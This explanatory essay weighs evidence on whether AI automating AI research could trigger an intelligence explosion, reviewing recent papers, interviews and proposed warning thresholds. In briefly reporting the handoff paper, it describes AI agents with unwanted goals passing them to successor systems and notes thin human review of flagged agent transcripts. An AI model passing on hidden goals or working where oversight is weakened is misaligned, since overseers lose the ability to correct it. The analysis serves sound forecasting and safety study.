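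A laboratory could also pass a high bar on AI research with little effect on the rest of the economy. At a closed workshop that CSET held in July 2025, some participants thought it self-evident that an AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need costly new data for each field. They disagree about two things that are still unknown: how well such an AI could learn a new task from few examples, and how much trial and error the task would need in the physical world. A new material, for example, still has to go through physical tests one after another, however quickly an AI can suggest the next one.

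Whether something counts as an intelligence explosion is a poor test of whether it is dangerous. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use "handoff" for the gradual delegation of all AI research to AI agents. Handoff is complete when AI does the work, reviews it and makes the decisions without people. If that happened at the old pace of progress, it would pass none of the bars in the table. Pistillo and colleagues argue that it would still be dangerous, because agents with unwanted goals could pass those goals on to their successors.

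### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues make the fullest recent case that an explosion driven by software alone is possible. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. That workforce would grow another 100-fold within months or years even if efficiency improved no faster than it does now. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

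They argue that a larger workforce should matter because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many researchers today. This is persuasive about losing researchers, but adding them might not help as much as removing them would hurt. A laboratory that lost 90% of its staff would have to drop good projects, while one with ten times the staff would also start on its weaker ideas.

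The paper weighs four kinds of friction.

- **Diminishing returns.** Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck emerged, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.
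- **Compute and data.** They call the evidence on compute mixed. The supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. AI can generate its own training data where a program can check the answers, but fields such as biology may depend on slower feedback from the real world.
- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** Indirect evidence from economic models suggests that fast enough automation could overcome these, but nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult.
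- **Processes that take time.** Training runs can last three months or more, and there is no direct evidence on how much this would slow an explosion.

Both the five-week figure and the tenfold increase hold only if compute, the most disputed friction, is not a bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r falls to about 1 or below when it accounts for compute.

Chan and colleagues say the productivity gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite the analysis by Cunningham and colleagues, which estimates a gain in research effort of about 9% per ECI point, when an explosion would require 15%, so the two papers aren't independent evidence that the threshold is near. Chan's co-authors include senior people at competing laboratories and some of the field's best-known academics, who consider the possibility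 of an explosion serious enough to prepare for.

### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert accepts that models have become central to building new models. He calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because friction uses up part of the gain from each cycle. On this view, AI keeps improving quickly, but without runaway progress.

Much of the evidence so far fits this description, because token use at OpenAI and code output at Anthropic have grown far more than the number of experiments or the pace of research.

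But losses don't rule out an explosion, because the loop can lose more than half of each gain and still accelerate. Suppose a new model could double the speed of research, but friction takes away 60% of the gain, so research goes 1.4 times as fast. If the next equally large improvement needs 1.3 times as much work, it still arrives slightly sooner than the last one did, but if it needs 1.5 times as much, it arrives later. Lambert's conclusion requires the losses to be large compared with the growing difficulty of research, or to increase as AI does more of the work. They might well increase, since more agents will duplicate more of each other's efforts.

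One reply to such objections is that friction can also fall. Chan and colleagues suggest that laboratories could avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving an existing model, and that further research could make small experiments better at predicting the results of large ones. World Commerce Review similarly argues that AI can offset the drag on growth from tasks only people can do by taking over new tasks fast enough.

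Another reply is that some of the losses come from company policy. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, those sessions could finish up to five times as fast. Each remaining human step holds up more work as the rest speeds up, so competition pushes companies to remove it. Removing these steps reduces oversight. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them.

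Lambert's account fits the record to date better than the replies do, because the replies depend mostly on automation that hasn't happened yet. But people still directed or supervised nearly everything in that period, so the record can't show how much friction would remain if laboratories stopped waiting for them.

### What 25 researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers found seven of the 25 through publications, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

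Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. But 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, and 11 mentioned compute as a possible limit. At least 11 people must therefore have both named the risk as severe and expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, so concern about automated research should not be read as a forecast of an explosion.

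Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research, but they disagreed about how hard the last part would be. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear route through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Participants offered several explanations for this difference. Company researchers said they had watched earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and some participants pointed out that the companies have investors to impress. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies.

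The interviews are useful for the reasons people gave, but the counts are weak evidence about researchers in general because only 14% of those invited took part and the sample wasn't random. Field developed the categories alone, and Claude helped classify the answers that appear in the charts. The paper also gives two different figures for how many participants expected companies to keep their most research-capable models for internal or government use. The abstract reports 17 of 25, while the results section reports half of the 20 who clearly answered.

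The definition may also have made the answers ambiguous. It described an intelligence explosion as "exponential growth in AI capabilities" that eventually continues without human intervention. Many measures of AI were already growing exponentially, so a participant could accept the first part without expecting any acceleration.

Participants also named milestones that would change their minds, most often improved coding, which came up eight times. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, up from a few percent at the start of 2025, but the ECI frontier has kept rising at about the same rate, so reaching a capability milestone doesn't settle a dispute about the pace of progress.

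### Why more data may not settle it

CSET's workshop found that people often talked past each other because they had different models of how research works. Its report describes four.

| Model | What happens as AI does more | Effect on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Gains compound, and AI soon overcomes each bottleneck | Keeps accelerating |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more, but returns are too low to compound | Levels off early |
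| Amdahl's law | Some tasks remain beyond AI | Faster, but people set the pace |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | Possibly very fast, with people still central |

People who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can both reconcile their views with evidence that seems to contradict them. If AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress sees a limit to its general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames the software around the model and expects a quick fix. If AI takes over more research tasks, the person who expects fast progress sees a strengthening feedback loop. The other replies that these tasks were the easy ones to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means that harder tasks will limit research sooner. It is hard to tell whether a bottleneck exists until it starts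 to slow progress.

Pistillo and colleagues take the rise in Anthropic's index to 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing high-level decisions to AI. Naam points out that the same chart shows no research that AI completed autonomously, and concludes that AI still needs skilled people to set direction. Naam's reading is closer to what the index measures, because a person still supervises the work that AI "leads". Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that people still make the consequential decisions.

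Ord cautions, on mathematical grounds, that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out that growth is heading for infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. Small differences near the threshold also lead to very different outcomes, and measurements of AI capability are rough. Ord still counts an accelerating loop as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests watching how the loop's strength changes and how far the generation time can fall.

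This is a good reason to give up on proving that a singularity is coming. It matters less for the practical bar, which is about whether three years of progress have already happened in one. The two sides could also agree beforehand on what would count, which would make awkward results harder to explain away.

### Observations for and against

There is no agreed threshold for an intelligence explosion. The thresholds below are judgements, based on the recent pace of about 14 ECI points a year and on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year. Three years of progress in one year would mean a gain of 42 ECI points or a 27-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency.

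| Observation | Counts for an explosion | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score | Rises at least 42 points in 12 months | Rises less than 18 points a year for two years after AI leads 75% of research |
| Algorithmic efficiency, by one consistent method | Grows at least 27-fold in 12 months | Grows threefold a year or less for two years after AI leads 75% of research |
| Development time from start to finish | Halves in each of two successive years, with no smaller gain per system | Changes by less than 10% in two years, with no larger gain per system |
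| Extra research output from a better model | At least 15% per ECI point in trials at three releases in a row | Below 5% per point in trials at three releases in a row |
| Advances that AI originated, weighted by compute saved | More than half for a full year | Less than a tenth for a full year after AI leads 75% of research |
| A laboratory whose chips and staff grow less than 10% in a year | Its pace of progress keeps rising over those 12 months | Its pace of progress falls over those 12 months |

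The 15% is based on the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues and an assumed r of 1. It would be lower if r were higher.

No single row would justify calling it an intelligence explosion. A 42-point rise could come from a huge increase in training compute, so it would need supporting evidence from the trials or from a laboratory that had stopped growing. If AI originated a high share of advances but the pace did not change, that would show automation without an explosion.

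The periods are long because people have drawn wrong conclusions from short ones before. The jump in Mythos Preview's scores in April 2026 suggested a much faster trend, but by September the industry's best scores were close to the old trend. Most of the evidence against an explosion also can't be collected until AI leads far more of the research than it did in August 2026, because both sides expect slow progress while people still direct most of the work.

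After a 12-month wait, three years of progress would already have happened. A government that wanted an earlier warning could watch for a 14-point rise in four months. That is the same pace, and the rise would still be several times larger than the shifts of a few points that can occur when Epoch AI recalculates its scores.
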